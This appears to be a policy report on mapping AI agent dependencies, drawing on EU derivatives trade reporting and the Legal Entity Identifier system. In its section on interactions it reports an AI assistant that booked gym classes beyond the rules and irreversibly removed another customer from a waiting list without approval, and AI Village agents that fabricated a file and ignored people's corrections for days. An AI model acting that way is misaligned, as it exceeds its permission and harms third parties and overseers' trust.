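# Interconnection reporting and dependency mapping for deployed AI agents

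## What a map of AI agent dependencies would show

Interconnection reporting means requiring firms to tell a public authority about their connections to other firms, such as debts and purchases of critical services. Dependency mapping turns those connections into a network that shows what else stops when one part stops. Financial regulators adopted such reporting on a large scale after the 2008 crisis, and software makers now list the components in their programs for similar reasons.

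AI agents raise the same need. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools, which are outside functions or services it can call, such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts the agent to use and answers for it. Deployers often buy the model, the tools or the whole agent from other firms, which have suppliers of their own. No public authority can currently see the resulting network.

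### The parts of a deployed agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian industry department, describes an agent's work as a loop of planning, acting and observing. The model, usually a large language model, receives instructions and produces a next step. Surrounding software, which the study calls the harness, turns that step into an action, such as a database query, and returns the result to the model as new input, and the loop repeats. Other software, called the scaffold, gives the model access to particular tools and to memory.

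Each of these parts, including memory, can come from a different organisation. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), distinguishes memory inside the agent from memory in an external database service, though it acknowledges that the second is really a kind of tool use. The paper also describes a hypothetical large retailer whose automated customer assistant reads stock and pricing systems, books deliveries and issues refunds. The assistant connects to payment processors, credit reference agencies, insurers and couriers, and to other AI agents that adjust prices and coordinate supply, but the customer sees only one chat window.

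The retailer may not have built any of it. Reid and colleagues list Microsoft and Amazon among the suppliers that sell agents as a service, which lets a firm deploy an agent without its own technical staff. Some deployments also divide one job among several agents. According to the DRCF, the insurer Allianz uses seven agents to process a single claim for spoiled food.

Two open standards make such connections easier to build. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, is a common way to connect agents to tools. The owner of a tool provides access to it through an MCP server. The agent's software retrieves a list of functions from the server, and the model chooses among them during the task. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in 2025, lets agents exchange tasks. An agent publishes a "card", a short machine-readable file that lists the tasks it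 accepts and the address to send them to. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and receives a result.

A dependency is a component or service whose failure or change would alter what an agent does. A declared dependency appears in a document, contract or configuration before the agent runs, while a runtime dependency is one the agent actually used during a run, whether or not anyone had declared it. A map drawn in advance can miss runtime dependencies because the owner of an MCP server can change the functions it offers after the deployer has approved the connection, and the model may call different functions from one day to the next. Under A2A, an agent that hands over a task need not learn which model or tools the other agent used to complete it. Neither protocol, by itself, sends a record of the exchange to an outside authority.

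### Contracts, technical dependencies and interactions

A dependency map is a network whose points are agents, models, tools and organisations. Its links can represent three different facts, and a map that mixes them will be misleading.

An investigator can learn from a contract who owes a service to whom, and whom to call when it fails. Contractual links are the easiest kind to collect, because the retailer's purchasing department probably keeps its contracts with the agent supplier and payment processor on file. But contracts are a poor guide to what the system actually uses. The retailer may pay for a standby courier that the assistant never calls, and a free software component can enter the system without a purchase.

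A map of technical dependencies would show who is affected if a model fails or its provider changes it. It can be traced by starting at the model and following the links to every agent that calls it, directly or through a supplier, regardless of who has contracts with whom. The retailer may have no contract with the company that runs the model and still lose its assistant when that company has an outage.

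An interaction is one exchange between an agent and a model, a tool or another agent. Investigators need records of interactions to find out how an error travelled. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, drew attention to a case that ABC News had just reported. An AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. A list of the assistant's tools would have shown, at most, that it could reach the booking system, so an investigator would need a record of the exchange to find out what happened to the other customer.

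A useful record of agent dependencies has to include changes to shared files as well as messages between agents. Reid and colleagues recount an episode from 2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. An agent running OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people. When it asked a second agent to look the list up, the second agent created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days on the search, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Someone reading only the chat would have missed the file that led the agents to keep believing in the list.

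The three kinds of link also differ in how much control anyone has over them. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation fully controls its internal links and can govern links to other organisations through contracts or platform terms, but that a link to an agent on the open web may have no governance at all. Such a link might appear only in the record of the interaction. Those records also take the most work to collect, since a firm may sign a few contracts in a year while its agents make thousands of calls in a day.

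### Ten agents, three suppliers and one shared model

A small invented example shows what a map could add. Ten deployers each run one agent. Supplier X provides four of the agents, Y provides three and Z provides three. A standard measure of concentration squares each supplier's share and adds the results:

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34

Economists call this sum the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is 1 when one supplier has the whole market and 0.33 when three suppliers have equal shares. The index for the ten agents is 0.34, so they are spread almost evenly across the three suppliers.

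Now suppose that X and Y both build their agents on model M, while Z uses another model, N. Seven of the ten agents depend on M and three on N:

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58

An outage at X would stop four agents, while an outage of M would stop seven. If M and N both run in the same data centre, the concentration index one layer further down is 1, and a failure there would stop all ten. Concentration among agents therefore depends on the layer being measured, and a figure means little unless the layer is stated.

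No single firm in the example can calculate the 0.58. Each deployer knows its own supplier and perhaps the underlying model. X knows about M and its own four customers. The provider of M has more of the necessary information because it supplies both X and Y, but it does not know about Z's three agents and may not know how many deployers X and Y serve. Reid and colleagues describe the same problem in real deployments that cross organisational boundaries. They write that the other parties' agents are likely to use the same few commercial models, and that a deployer cannot observe this unless a shared agreement requires the parties to disclose it.

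The index is crude and can overstate or understate risk. It counts every agent equally, although one might move money while another tidies meeting notes. It also ignores fallbacks. If X can switch its agents to N within minutes, an outage of M matters much less than 0.58 suggests. The index also treats M and N as independent. That may be reasonable for outages but not for mistakes, since models that look separate on a map could still make many of the same ones. Kim and others, cited by Reid and colleagues, studied more than 350 language models and found that when two models both answer wrongly, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

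It is also unclear how much this concentration matters for a whole market. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, builds a stylised model in which the concentration of infrastructure and the visibility of agents to supervisors both influence systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads through the financial system. Gong argues that how institutions distribute, connect and govern their agents matters more than how intelligent the models are. That is plausible, but the paper's empirical part is exploratory and, as Gong acknowledges, does not validate the full model. A dependency map would supply some of the data needed to test it properly.

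### Official publications in the UK and Australia

British and Australian bodies took up the subject in 2026, mostly in non-binding documents. The DRCF brings together the UK's regulators for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications. In a March 2026 paper, it warned that poor transparency between agents, together with errors that cascade from one system to the next, can make it harder to establish who is responsible. It added that mapping systems "could help". The paper is a foresight exercise and does not commit any of the four regulators to making such a map.

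Several respondents to the forum's call for views wanted regulators to require firms to govern their AI supply chains, including how risk spreads from one component to another. Industry respondents preferred oversight of outputs and outcomes, objecting that monitoring every step of a decision made by several agents is hard in practice. This is a reasonable argument against making firms report every interaction, but a much weaker one against making them name the model an agent runs on, which is one fact per agent. Oversight of outcomes would also not reveal the shared model in the example above until it failed.

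The Australian study is more detailed, though it too makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to anything. Reid and colleagues identify two gaps relevant to mapping. The first is in attribution, because each organisation logs its own agents and nobody can join the logs of different organisations to reconstruct an incident. They suggest a shared way of identifying agents, a log that reveals tampering, and a cryptographic signature from each participant on its own part of the record. They note that a signature shows only that the participant has vouched for the record, not that an action took place. The second gap concerns patterns across a whole population of agents, which a deployer would miss even if it knew everything about its own agents. A marketplace operator could watch for such patterns on its own platform, but on the open internet no operator stands between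 the parties, so by default nobody is in a position to see them.

The best argument for waiting comes from the same study, which consulted a selection of firms and found that, as of mid-2026, few organisations deliberately connect agents to one another; many customer-facing systems have only one agent active at a time. If that holds more widely, a record of exchanges between agents would contain little so far. But agents that never exchange a message can still be exposed together, as the ten in the example are, because they share a supplier's supplier. The study also predicts that monitoring of whole populations of agents would be cheaper to build now than after large numbers are in operation.

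Cyber security agencies have concentrated on what each organisation should do for itself. *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), summarises joint guidance from May 2026 as covering risks from an agent's components, integrations and downstream use. NCSC-NZ wrote the guidance with other agencies, including Australia's and Britain's. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) asked organisations to monitor their agents' activities and interactions with other systems. A deployer that follows this advice will have better records of its own agents but still won't know that six other deployers rely on M.

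### Five design questions

An authority that wanted to assemble the information that deployers and suppliers hold would have to make five choices. Existing schemes in finance and software differ on these same choices.

The authority must decide what firms report. Contracts between deployers and their suppliers would provide only the 0.34 figure, and the name of the model behind each agent would provide the 0.58 figure. Neither would let the authority trace an error from one agent to the next. Firms would have to report interactions between agents for that, which would mean far more data.

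Deployers, suppliers or both could report each link. Deployers know what they use their agents for but may not know about M, while suppliers know the model but may not know how it is used. If both report the same link, the authority can compare the two reports, but this doubles the work and keeps producing discrepancies that somebody has to resolve.

Inconsistent identifiers can make the map wrong even when every report is complete and honest. If X reports M under its trade name and Y reports it under the name of the cloud product through which it rents M, a computer will count two models and return 0.34 again. Reports need to use the same names for the same organisations, models and agents.

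If Y leaves the model field blank, the authority can still work out limits for the index, which is 0.58 if Y uses M, 0.52 if Y uses N, and 0.34 if Y uses some third model. An agent that nobody reports leaves no blank field, so the authority needs a second source to find it, such as a report from the other party or a log of what agents actually called.

Finally, someone has to decide who may see the map. It would help the seven deployers that rely on M and a regulator planning for an outage. It would also help an attacker, because it shows which single failure would stop the most agents, and a competitor, who could use it to identify X's customers. If an authority published the 0.58 figure without names, the market would learn of the concentration, but each deployer would be unsure whether it was among the seven.

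## Derivatives trade repositories: one report or two for each deal

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a share price or whether a borrower defaults. Banks, funds and companies arrange many of these contracts privately, or "over the counter", and before the financial crisis they had no general duty to report them to an authority. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and the US government rescued the insurer AIG, which had sold other firms protection against defaults. Supervisors could ask each firm for its own books, but they could not see who owed what to whom across the market, so they could not judge which firms would fail next. Someone who tried to map the dependencies of the ten deployers by asking one of them would have much the same problem.

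A year later, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies met in Pittsburgh. Their commitments included a requirement that firms report over-the-counter contracts to trade repositories, which are regulated databases of derivatives (Hamilton, 2009, *G-20 Calls for Broad Financial Regulatory Reform*). The commitment did not specify whether one or both parties to a contract should report it.

The EU's European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) introduced dual-sided reporting, which requires both parties to a derivatives deal to report it. Firms began sending reports in February 2014. *Doubts plague Emir reporting clean-up*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, called this requirement unique among major financial jurisdictions, which implies that one party's report was enough in the others.

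### How a report reaches the authorities

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt and an investment fund in Dublin agree an interest rate swap, in which one pays a fixed rate and the other a rate that moves with the market. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, supervises the repositories that collect reports of such deals and writes the detailed reporting rules. According to ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026), the bank and the fund must each report the swap within one business day of agreeing it, and again whenever they change or end it. Each can pay another firm to send its reports but normally remains legally responsible for them. The bank and the fund can use different repositories.

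The repository first checks each report against ESMA's validation rules and rejects it if, for example, a required field is empty or in the wrong format. These checks can miss an incorrect price that is properly formatted.

Next, in a step called pairing, the repository looks for the other party's report of the same swap. According to ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2020* (2021), it searches by the reporting party's code, the other party's code and a trade identifier. If the bank's report reads "bank, fund, trade 123", the repository looks for one that reads "fund, bank, trade 123". Each party code is a Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that identifies one legal entity. The two parties have to agree on the trade identifier between themselves.

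In the last step, matching, the repository compares the other details of the two reports, such as the amount and the dates. A-Team Insight's *EMIR and MiFID Transaction Reporting Challenges Continue to Trouble Firms and Regulators*, written after ESMA released figures for 2019, put the number of critical fields at 47. Some of them, such as the time of the trade, only have to agree within a set range.

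Repositories then send authorities two main kinds of file. One contains every event in the life of each contract, and the other gives the state of all open contracts at the end of the day. In 2025 the repositories received an average of 53 million new or updated records a day, and the end-of-day file held about 35 million. An authority's legal task determines how much of this data it can see. ESMA and the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, can see all transactions. The EU's energy regulator can see only contracts based on energy or emission allowances, and a national authority can see those that involve the firms and markets it supervises.

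### How many reports agree

For the first five years the public had no official figure for matching. Risk.net obtained one from ESMA through a freedom of information request and discussed it in *Counterparty risk, EU securitisation and Emir problems* (2019). In February 2019, repositories paired 86% of reports, up from 55% in 2016, but the average matching rate was 40%. A-Team Insight suggested that true agreement could be even lower, because ESMA may have counted deals that one party reports for both sides. Those reports should match perfectly, since the same firm writes them.

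According to ESMA's report on 2020, about 47% of open derivatives, or some 20 million, were unpaired. Pairing had improved during the year from around 40% to 53%, so the 86% from 2019 must be based on a different measure. The 2020 count covered every derivative still open on a given day. It probably included many contracts that had ended without anyone closing the record, since hundreds of thousands had last received a valuation between 2015 and 2018.

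The two-party rule let ESMA estimate how many reports were missing. It looked for contracts that firm A had reported with firm B when B had reported none with A, leaving out firms outside the European Economic Area. On a typical day in 2020 it found between 3.2 and 3.7 million such contracts, or 8–9% of those that repositories could try to pair. B was not always at fault, since A might have reported more than the law required, or the two firms' countries might have defined a derivative differently.

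In a further 2.5 to 3 million cases, both firms had reported but gave different numbers of contracts between them. ESMA gave the example of one firm reporting 1,000 contracts and the other reporting one. This can happen when one side reports every trade and the other reports a combined position.

Subtracting both groups from the 20 million leaves about two thirds of the unpaired reports. This estimate is rough because the figures cover slightly different dates and populations, but it suggests that most unpaired reports had a counterpart on file that the repository could not match to them. If so, the lack of a shared trade identifier accounted for more unpaired reports than missing counterparts did. ESMA listed disagreement over who generates the identifier among the main causes.

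ESMA found that the share of unpaired reports fell from about 30% in mid-2024 to 10–12% at the end of 2025. Revised rules in 2024 required firms to send reports in XML, a common format that labels data so computers can read it, and to use the same template for every repository. They also introduced a global product identifier for derivatives that had no securities code.

ESMA considers this standardisation a key driver of the improvement. It is hard to say how much of the fall in unpaired reports is due to standardisation, because the product identifier is not among the three items ESMA used for pairing in its 2020 report. Standardisation should help more with matching. Measuring from mid-2024 also makes the improvement look larger, since firms had only just moved to the new system and were still getting used to it.

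Supervisors were also pressing firms to correct their reports. In one exercise, ESMA asked 18 national authorities to contact 86 reporting entities about 228 problems. A year later, the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half in 149 (65%) of those cases. ESMA credits most of this improvement to the follow-up, which is plausible, but quality was rising generally and some of these firms might have improved anyway.

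Supervisors cannot tell from a discrepancy alone which party made the mistake. If the Frankfurt bank reports ten open swaps with the Dublin fund and the fund reports eight, the bank may have failed to close two or the fund may have failed to report two. ESMA notes that such an error cannot be assigned to one party in advance, so supervisors may need to contact both, which can involve two national authorities if the parties are in different countries. In 2024, EU authorities imposed only one fine, of €90,000, for breaches of the reporting duty.

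Regulators can also lack ready access to data that firms have reported correctly. A-Team Insight reports that the repository Regis-TR paid a €56,000 fine because its systems had not given regulators direct and immediate access to some of its records between February 2014 and October 2016. Those records included all 2.9 billion of its trade valuations.

### What authorities have done with the data

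Even with these faults, the data has been useful in several periods of market stress. During the energy crisis of 2022–2023, national authorities checked the derivatives data almost daily to monitor the market and inform possible policy responses. In 2023, when prices for insurance against default by European banks swung sharply and several US regional banks came under strain, authorities searched the data to find which domestic firms might be exposed, which is close to the question nobody could answer about Lehman.

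ESMA also describes slower analytical work, in which its staff studied a group of sterling funds that use derivatives to match investors' long-term liabilities. The staff recalculated the value of each fund's swaps under a series of interest rate shocks and estimated how much cash the funds would have to hand over. They had to combine the repository data with data on securities lending and on the funds themselves, because derivatives are only one way a fund can owe money.

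Supervisors also use the data for more routine tasks, such as checking whether firms send trades through a clearing house when the law requires it. ESMA used the data to simulate how many firms would fall under new clearing thresholds before it proposed them. Most of this work is monitoring and rule-making, so it is hard to show that the repositories have prevented a particular failure. The European Central Bank, which uses the data to study links between banks and other financial firms, still finds that poor data quality significantly limits what it can do.

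### ESMA's plan to "report once"

Firms have argued for years that the second report costs more than it is worth, and in July 2026 ESMA partly agreed. Its *Final Report On the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) identifies dual-sided reporting as one of the three largest sources of cost in EU transaction reporting, and the largest for non-financial companies. Firms spend less on sending the second report than on finding out why the two reports differ, contacting the other party and sending corrections, which takes dedicated staff and systems. ESMA concluded that this work adds too little supervisory value where the two reports largely repeat each other.

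ESMA still decided against full single-sided reporting, because two independent reports let authorities check whether the data is consistent and notice gaps. *Counterparty risk, EU securitisation and Emir problems* had similarly argued in 2019 that with only one report for each trade, an unknown and presumably large share of the data would be wrong without anyone being able to detect it. A low matching rate is embarrassing, but single-sided reporting would hide the errors without removing them.

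ESMA instead proposes more delegated reporting. When a financial firm trades with a non-financial company, the financial firm would report for both. EU law already requires this where the company's derivatives business is small, and makes the financial firm legally liable for the report. Extending the rule would free many firms from reporting with little loss of data, since non-financial companies are about 55% of the entities with a reporting duty but make less than 10% of reported trades. Repositories would no longer need to reconcile those reports.

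Letting a bank report for both itself and its customer is hard to reconcile with ESMA's reason for rejecting single-sided reporting. The bank's two entries will agree whether or not they are right, so they don't give the authority an independent check. ESMA responds that the customer would still have to supply any details the bank cannot be expected to know, and would be responsible for their accuracy. The two firms would also still have a separate duty to compare their portfolios. These safeguards help, but they depend on the firms finding the error themselves.

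The larger question is who should report trades between two financial firms, which ESMA has left to later rules. It favours giving the duty to the "most sophisticated counterparty", but wants to keep the option of having both parties continue to report some or all of the data.

Delegated reporting is an interim measure. ESMA's long-term aim is to let firms "report once" by merging three EU reporting regimes into one. The three regimes cover derivatives, securities lending and similar financing, and trades in financial instruments generally. ESMA estimates that the whole plan would save the industry between €250 million and €1 billion a year. That estimate includes savings from removing duplicate reports across regimes, not just those from single-sided reporting.

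The estimate is also fairly loose. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed a small sample of firms, and ESMA scaled up the results in three different ways. The estimates of the present annual cost ranged from about €1 billion to €4.2 billion, but all three methods gave a saving of 22–24%. ESMA takes some reassurance from this agreement, though the methods all use the same survey answers, so an error in the survey would affect all three. Firms would first have to spend roughly €0.9 billion to €3.6 billion on the change, which ESMA expects them to recover in three to four years. The plan also needs new EU legislation.

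### Two reports of one call between agents

An authority that wanted records of interactions between agents would face the same choice. When a retailer's assistant asks a courier's agent to book a delivery, the retailer, the courier, or both could report the call.

Suppose 1,000 such calls take place and each side reports 90% of them. Under a single-sided rule, the authority receives 900 reports from the calling side. It cannot tell that 100 calls are missing, because 900 reports look the same whether there were 900 calls or 1,000.

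Now suppose both sides report, and that whether one side reports a call has no bearing on whether the other does. The authority then receives:

- 0.9 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 810 pairs
- 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 180 single reports, 90 from each side
- 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10 calls that nobody reports

It has now seen 990 calls instead of 900, and it can also estimate the ten that are still missing. Of the 900 calls that the called side reported, the calling side reported 810, or 90%. If the calling side reports 90% of all calls, its own 900 reports imply a total of 1,000:

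900 ÷ (810 ÷ 900) = 900 × 900 ÷ 810 = 1,000

Biologists use this method, known as capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks. In the agent example, chance would usually move the estimate by only three or four calls, while the serious errors come from the method's assumptions.

### When the estimate is wrong

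The table shows what happens when one assumption fails at a time. The true total is 1,000 in every row.

| Situation | Reports from calling side | Reports from called side | Pairs | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides report independently | 900 | 900 | 810 | 1,000 |
| Same software fault on both sides | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Codes disagree in a tenth of pairs | 900 | 900 | 729 | 1,111 |
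| 300 calls go to agents outside the law's reach | 780 | 630 | 567 | 867 |

In the second row, both agents use the same logging software, and a fault in it drops the same 100 calls on each side. All the remaining reports match, so the authority estimates that nothing is missing. This could easily happen if supplier X provides the agents at both ends of a call, because X's software may well write both reports. They would then match for the same reason delegated derivatives reports do, which is that one firm wrote both. If the two sides lost only some of the same calls, the estimate would fall between 900 and 1,000.

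A missing shared code has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. When two sides record the same call under different codes, the authority counts one pair as two single reports. If this happens to 81 of the 810 pairs, the authority ends up with 729 pairs and 342 single reports. It would count these as 1,071 calls, already more than took place, and the formula would add another 40. At the 47% unpaired rate that ESMA found for derivatives in 2020, the formula would be almost useless. Agents would therefore need to agree on a code during the call, for example by having the calling agent create one and send it with the request.

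The last row shows a case in which 300 of the 1,000 calls go to agents in countries where the reporting duty does not apply. The authority gets no second report for those calls, and deployers report only half of them because they know nobody can check. The calling side reports 630 of the 700 domestic calls and 150 of the 300 foreign ones, 780 in all. The domestic reports still give the correct estimate of 700. The authority has nothing to compare the 150 foreign reports with, so the formula in effect applies the 90% domestic reporting rate to them and gives 167 instead of 300. ESMA leaves contracts with parties outside the European Economic Area out of pairing, which avoids false alarms about missing second reports but means the authority must rely on one side's report.

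Even a reliable two-sided system could be expensive. With two reports per call, ten thousand agents each making 5,000 calls a day would produce 100 million reports a day, nearly twice the daily inflow of derivatives records in the EU. Somebody might also have to investigate each unpaired report, which firms in ESMA's review found to be the most costly work.

An authority could avoid much of this by asking for a sample. If every call had a random code shared by both sides, the authority could require each side to send only the records whose codes ended in two particular digits, or about one call in a hundred. It would announce the digits after the calls were made, so that firms could not take special care over those calls, and firms would have to keep all their records until then. The authority could use the sample to estimate what share of calls each side fails to record, subject to the same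 errors as before, but the sample could miss a rare link between two agents.

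## The Legal Entity Identifier and the pooling of data across borders

A repository can pair two reports of one deal only if both identify the firms the same way, and in 2008 the financial industry had no common system for doing so. One bank might have recorded a trading partner as "Lehman Brothers International (Europe)", another as "LBIE" and a third under an internal customer number. A computer comparing these entries would treat them as different companies. It might also merge two Lehman subsidiaries with similar names, a serious error because a creditor of one subsidiary usually has no claim on another.

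The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. In its *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019), it wrote that the financial crisis had shown how hard it was to identify the parties to cross-border deals quickly and accurately. The G20 supported a common code in 2011, and the FSB helped design the system that issues it.

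### How the code works

A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) has 20 characters. The first four show which organisation issued it, the next 14 distinguish the entity from others with the same issuer, and the last two are check digits, which let a computer detect typing errors.

A short invented code, 5B, shows how check digits work. The computer replaces each letter with a number, starting with A = 10, so 5B becomes 511. It then adds two zeros, divides by 97 and subtracts the remainder from 98:

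51,100 ÷ 97 = 526, remainder 78

98 − 78 = 20

The complete code is 5B20. Anyone who receives it can convert the letter back to its number and divide the result, 51,120, by 97. An intact code leaves a remainder of 1. If someone types 5C20 by mistake, the remainder is 4 and the computer rejects the code. An LEI works in the same way, with 18 characters in place of two. The check cannot catch a bank that enters the wrong company's code, because that code also has correct check digits.

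Companies get their codes from competing issuers, which include stock exchanges, business registers and statistical offices. The FSB counted 33 issuers in 2019. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit that the FSB set up in 2014, accredits the issuers and publishes all the records free of charge. A committee of more than 70 public authorities oversees GLEIF.

A company that wants a code submits its name, address and other details, and the issuer checks them against a public register or legal documents. The company must confirm the details every year and pay a renewal fee. In 2019 a company in almost any country could get its first code for $65 or less and renew it for $50 or less. In 2016 the largest issuers charged at least $160 for a first code.

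### Lapsed codes and missing parents

The number of codes is still growing quickly. Kech (2026) reported on GLEIF's blog that more than 355,000 new codes were issued in 2025. There were 3.1 million active codes at the end of June 2026, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026), but "active" includes codes whose owners have missed the annual renewal. Only 62% of active codes were in good standing, and about 1.18 million were not.

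GLEIF also publishes a data quality score, which was 99.99 in February 2026 (*Global LEI Data Quality Report*, 2026). The score evidently does not measure how recently companies have confirmed their details.

How much a lapse matters depends on what the code is used for. WatersTechnology's *Lapsed LEIs* reported that Stephan Wolf, then GLEIF's chief executive, argued that a lapsed code remains valid. He was right about joining databases, since two old reports with the same lapsed code still refer to the same company. But the company may have moved, merged or changed its name. The FSB warned that an issuer might fail to recognise a renamed company and give it a second code, which would split its records between two codes.

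Renewal rates differ widely between countries. In the second quarter of 2026, companies in Japan renewed 89.8% of their codes, while companies in China renewed 2.2%. The fee is probably not the main reason. In 2019, when Chinese companies paid nothing for their codes, they renewed 57% of them, compared with 92% in Japan.

An LEI record can also show who owns a company. Since 2017, issuers have asked for the direct parent and the ultimate parent, defined as companies that include the entity in their consolidated accounts. GLEIF gives these figures for direct parents in June 2026:

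| Answer | Share of entities |
|---|---|
| Parent has an LEI | 4% |
| Parent has no LEI | 4% |
| Relationship is not public | 3% |
| No parent under the definition | 89% |

Some of the 89% reflects companies that have no parent to report, either because they are independent or because they belong to a family, which does not publish consolidated accounts. But a company can also give the same answer when another firm controls it without consolidating its accounts, so someone who used the records to map control would miss some links. About half of the parents that companies did name had no code. Where both the company and its direct parent had codes, issuers had fully checked only 51% of the links.

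### "No LEI, no trade"

Most companies did not get an LEI voluntarily. The FSB found that the number of LEIs rose markedly when the EU introduced its derivatives reporting rules in 2014 and again around January 2018, when MiFID II, its law on trading in financial instruments, took effect. Adoption was generally much lower in countries that only encouraged companies to use the code or asked for it only if they already had one.

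The EU's approach is commonly known as "no LEI, no trade". A markets regulator supervises investment firms but not most of their customers, so it cannot easily order a furniture manufacturer to get an LEI. But it can tell the manufacturer's bank not to carry out reportable trades for the manufacturer until it has one. The bank then has a reason to press its customer to get an LEI, and the customer must pay a small fee or lose access to the market. ESMA recommended this kind of rule to the FSB for parties it does not supervise directly.

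The same arrangement helps explain the lapses. ESMA said that firms with their own duty to report derivatives must keep their codes up to date, and lapsed codes made up less than 1% of the codes in derivatives reports. But a bank did not have to make sure that its customers renewed theirs, so the furniture manufacturer could buy a code for one trade and never pay to renew it.

Coverage is also low outside the markets where the code is compulsory. In 2019, LEIs identified the reporting firm for nearly 100% of the value of privately arranged derivatives in most of the FSB's member jurisdictions. But only 2–7% of eligible legal entities in Canada, the EU and the US had one, and the share was lower elsewhere. The FSB found that many smaller companies saw little benefit in paying for a code that mainly helped regulators and large banks.

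### Three designs for a global view

The LEI was meant to help authorities combine data from different countries. By September 2014, firms had opened or announced 25 derivatives repositories in 11 jurisdictions. A supervisor who wanted to see all of one bank's contracts might have to search many of them, each with its own formats and access rules. Earlier that year, the FSB's *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014) had set out three designs for consultation:

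- **Central database.** Repositories would regularly send their records to one facility, which would remove duplicates, hide names where necessary and answer authorities' requests.
- **Central index.** The records would stay in the repositories, and an index would show which repository held what. When an authority asked a question, the system would fetch the relevant records and combine them.
- **Separate collection.** Each authority would obtain raw records from each repository and combine them itself.

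Authorities already collected data separately, but this could not produce a global view because no authority had access to every repository. Separate collection also made it hard to share anonymous data about individual firms. If a bank appears as "Firm 12" in one repository and "Firm 7" in another, an outsider cannot tell that the records concern the same bank. A central system could give the bank a single pseudonym.

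The OTC Space's *Feedback to The FSB on Their Data Aggregation Consultation* quotes one industry respondent, the FOA, as arguing that the FSB should define the purpose of combining the data before studying how to do it. The FSB had listed what authorities needed the data for, but the objection was reasonable because the purpose determines how much detail is needed. An authority can measure the size of a market from totals, but it needs names to trace a failing bank's contracts.

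In September 2014, the FSB (2014) concluded that both central designs were "highly preferable" to separate collection, but it did not choose between them or start building either. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014), the final study had recommended that work on a global system not wait for common codes. The FSB nevertheless postponed detailed work on technology and costs until there was progress on codes and legal changes.

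### The legal barriers

Markets Media's *FSB highlights trade reporting problems* cites an FSB estimate that reporting rules covered 80–100% of new interest rate and currency derivatives in most member jurisdictions. But the FSB's *Thematic Review on OTC Derivatives Trade Reporting* (2015) found two kinds of legal barrier. One restricted what firms could report abroad, and the other restricted what foreign authorities could see.

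One country could require a bank to name its customer while another forbade it. In many countries the customer could resolve the conflict by consenting to disclosure, though some countries required new consent for every trade. Several authorities let banks leave out the customer's identity in such cases, a practice known as masking. Some of these authorities relied on the banks' statements that a foreign law prevented disclosure and did not check the law themselves.

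Access for foreign authorities was even more limited. Ten jurisdictions, including China, India and Japan, had no legal arrangements for giving them direct access. The US had such arrangements, but a foreign regulator first had to promise to indemnify the repository and its US regulator against certain losses. Several authorities said this would be very difficult for them, and no foreign authority had access to the data reported under US rules.

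The EU, by contrast, let an authority from a country with its own repository see EU data directly only after the two sides had concluded an international agreement. Some US authorities pointed out that American law might treat such an agreement as a treaty, which they had no power to make. Each side's rules allowed the other access in theory, but neither side could use it.

Even an authority with access to several repositories would have struggled to add up their data. The FSB found signs that the same trades had been counted more than once. A contract could appear in two countries' repositories because both required a report, and without a common transaction code nobody could be sure that the two records were of the same contract.

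The FSB's members agreed to remove the barriers by June 2018. The FSB (2016) reported that some jurisdictions still had no concrete plans to do so. By September 2018, all but three of the FSB's 25 member jurisdictions had dealt with the barriers to reporting, according to *Trade reporting legal barriers* (2018). That count is a little generous because the FSB treated a barrier as dealt with if a customer could remove it with a single standing consent. Five jurisdictions still allowed masking, though typically for 5% of trades or fewer.

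Progress on access was slower. Twelve jurisdictions had changed their laws or were doing so, and there were numerous agreements between authorities. These helped the signatories but did not provide a global view. The FSB does not appear to have begun a formal project to build a central system.

Changes in the market may have made such a system less urgent. In a 2017 statement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *FSB reports on reforms to OTC derivatives markets* (2017), the FSB credited clearing houses with simplifying much of the web of derivatives. A clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so it has a record of every contract it clears. But it does not see contracts that firms keep between themselves or clear elsewhere. In the same statement, the FSB also called for quick work to make repository data easier to combine.

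### Why the codes fared better

Work on common codes continued while the central database stalled. In 2017, international standard setters published final guidance on a Unique Transaction Identifier and a Unique Product Identifier. The transaction code begins with the LEI of the party that creates it, followed by characters that party chooses, so two banks cannot accidentally give different trades the same code, even without coordinating. The product code identifies the type of derivative, so authorities can add up contracts of the same kind without comparing descriptions. The EU's reporting rules have used the global product code since 2024, 15 years after the G20 called for repositories.

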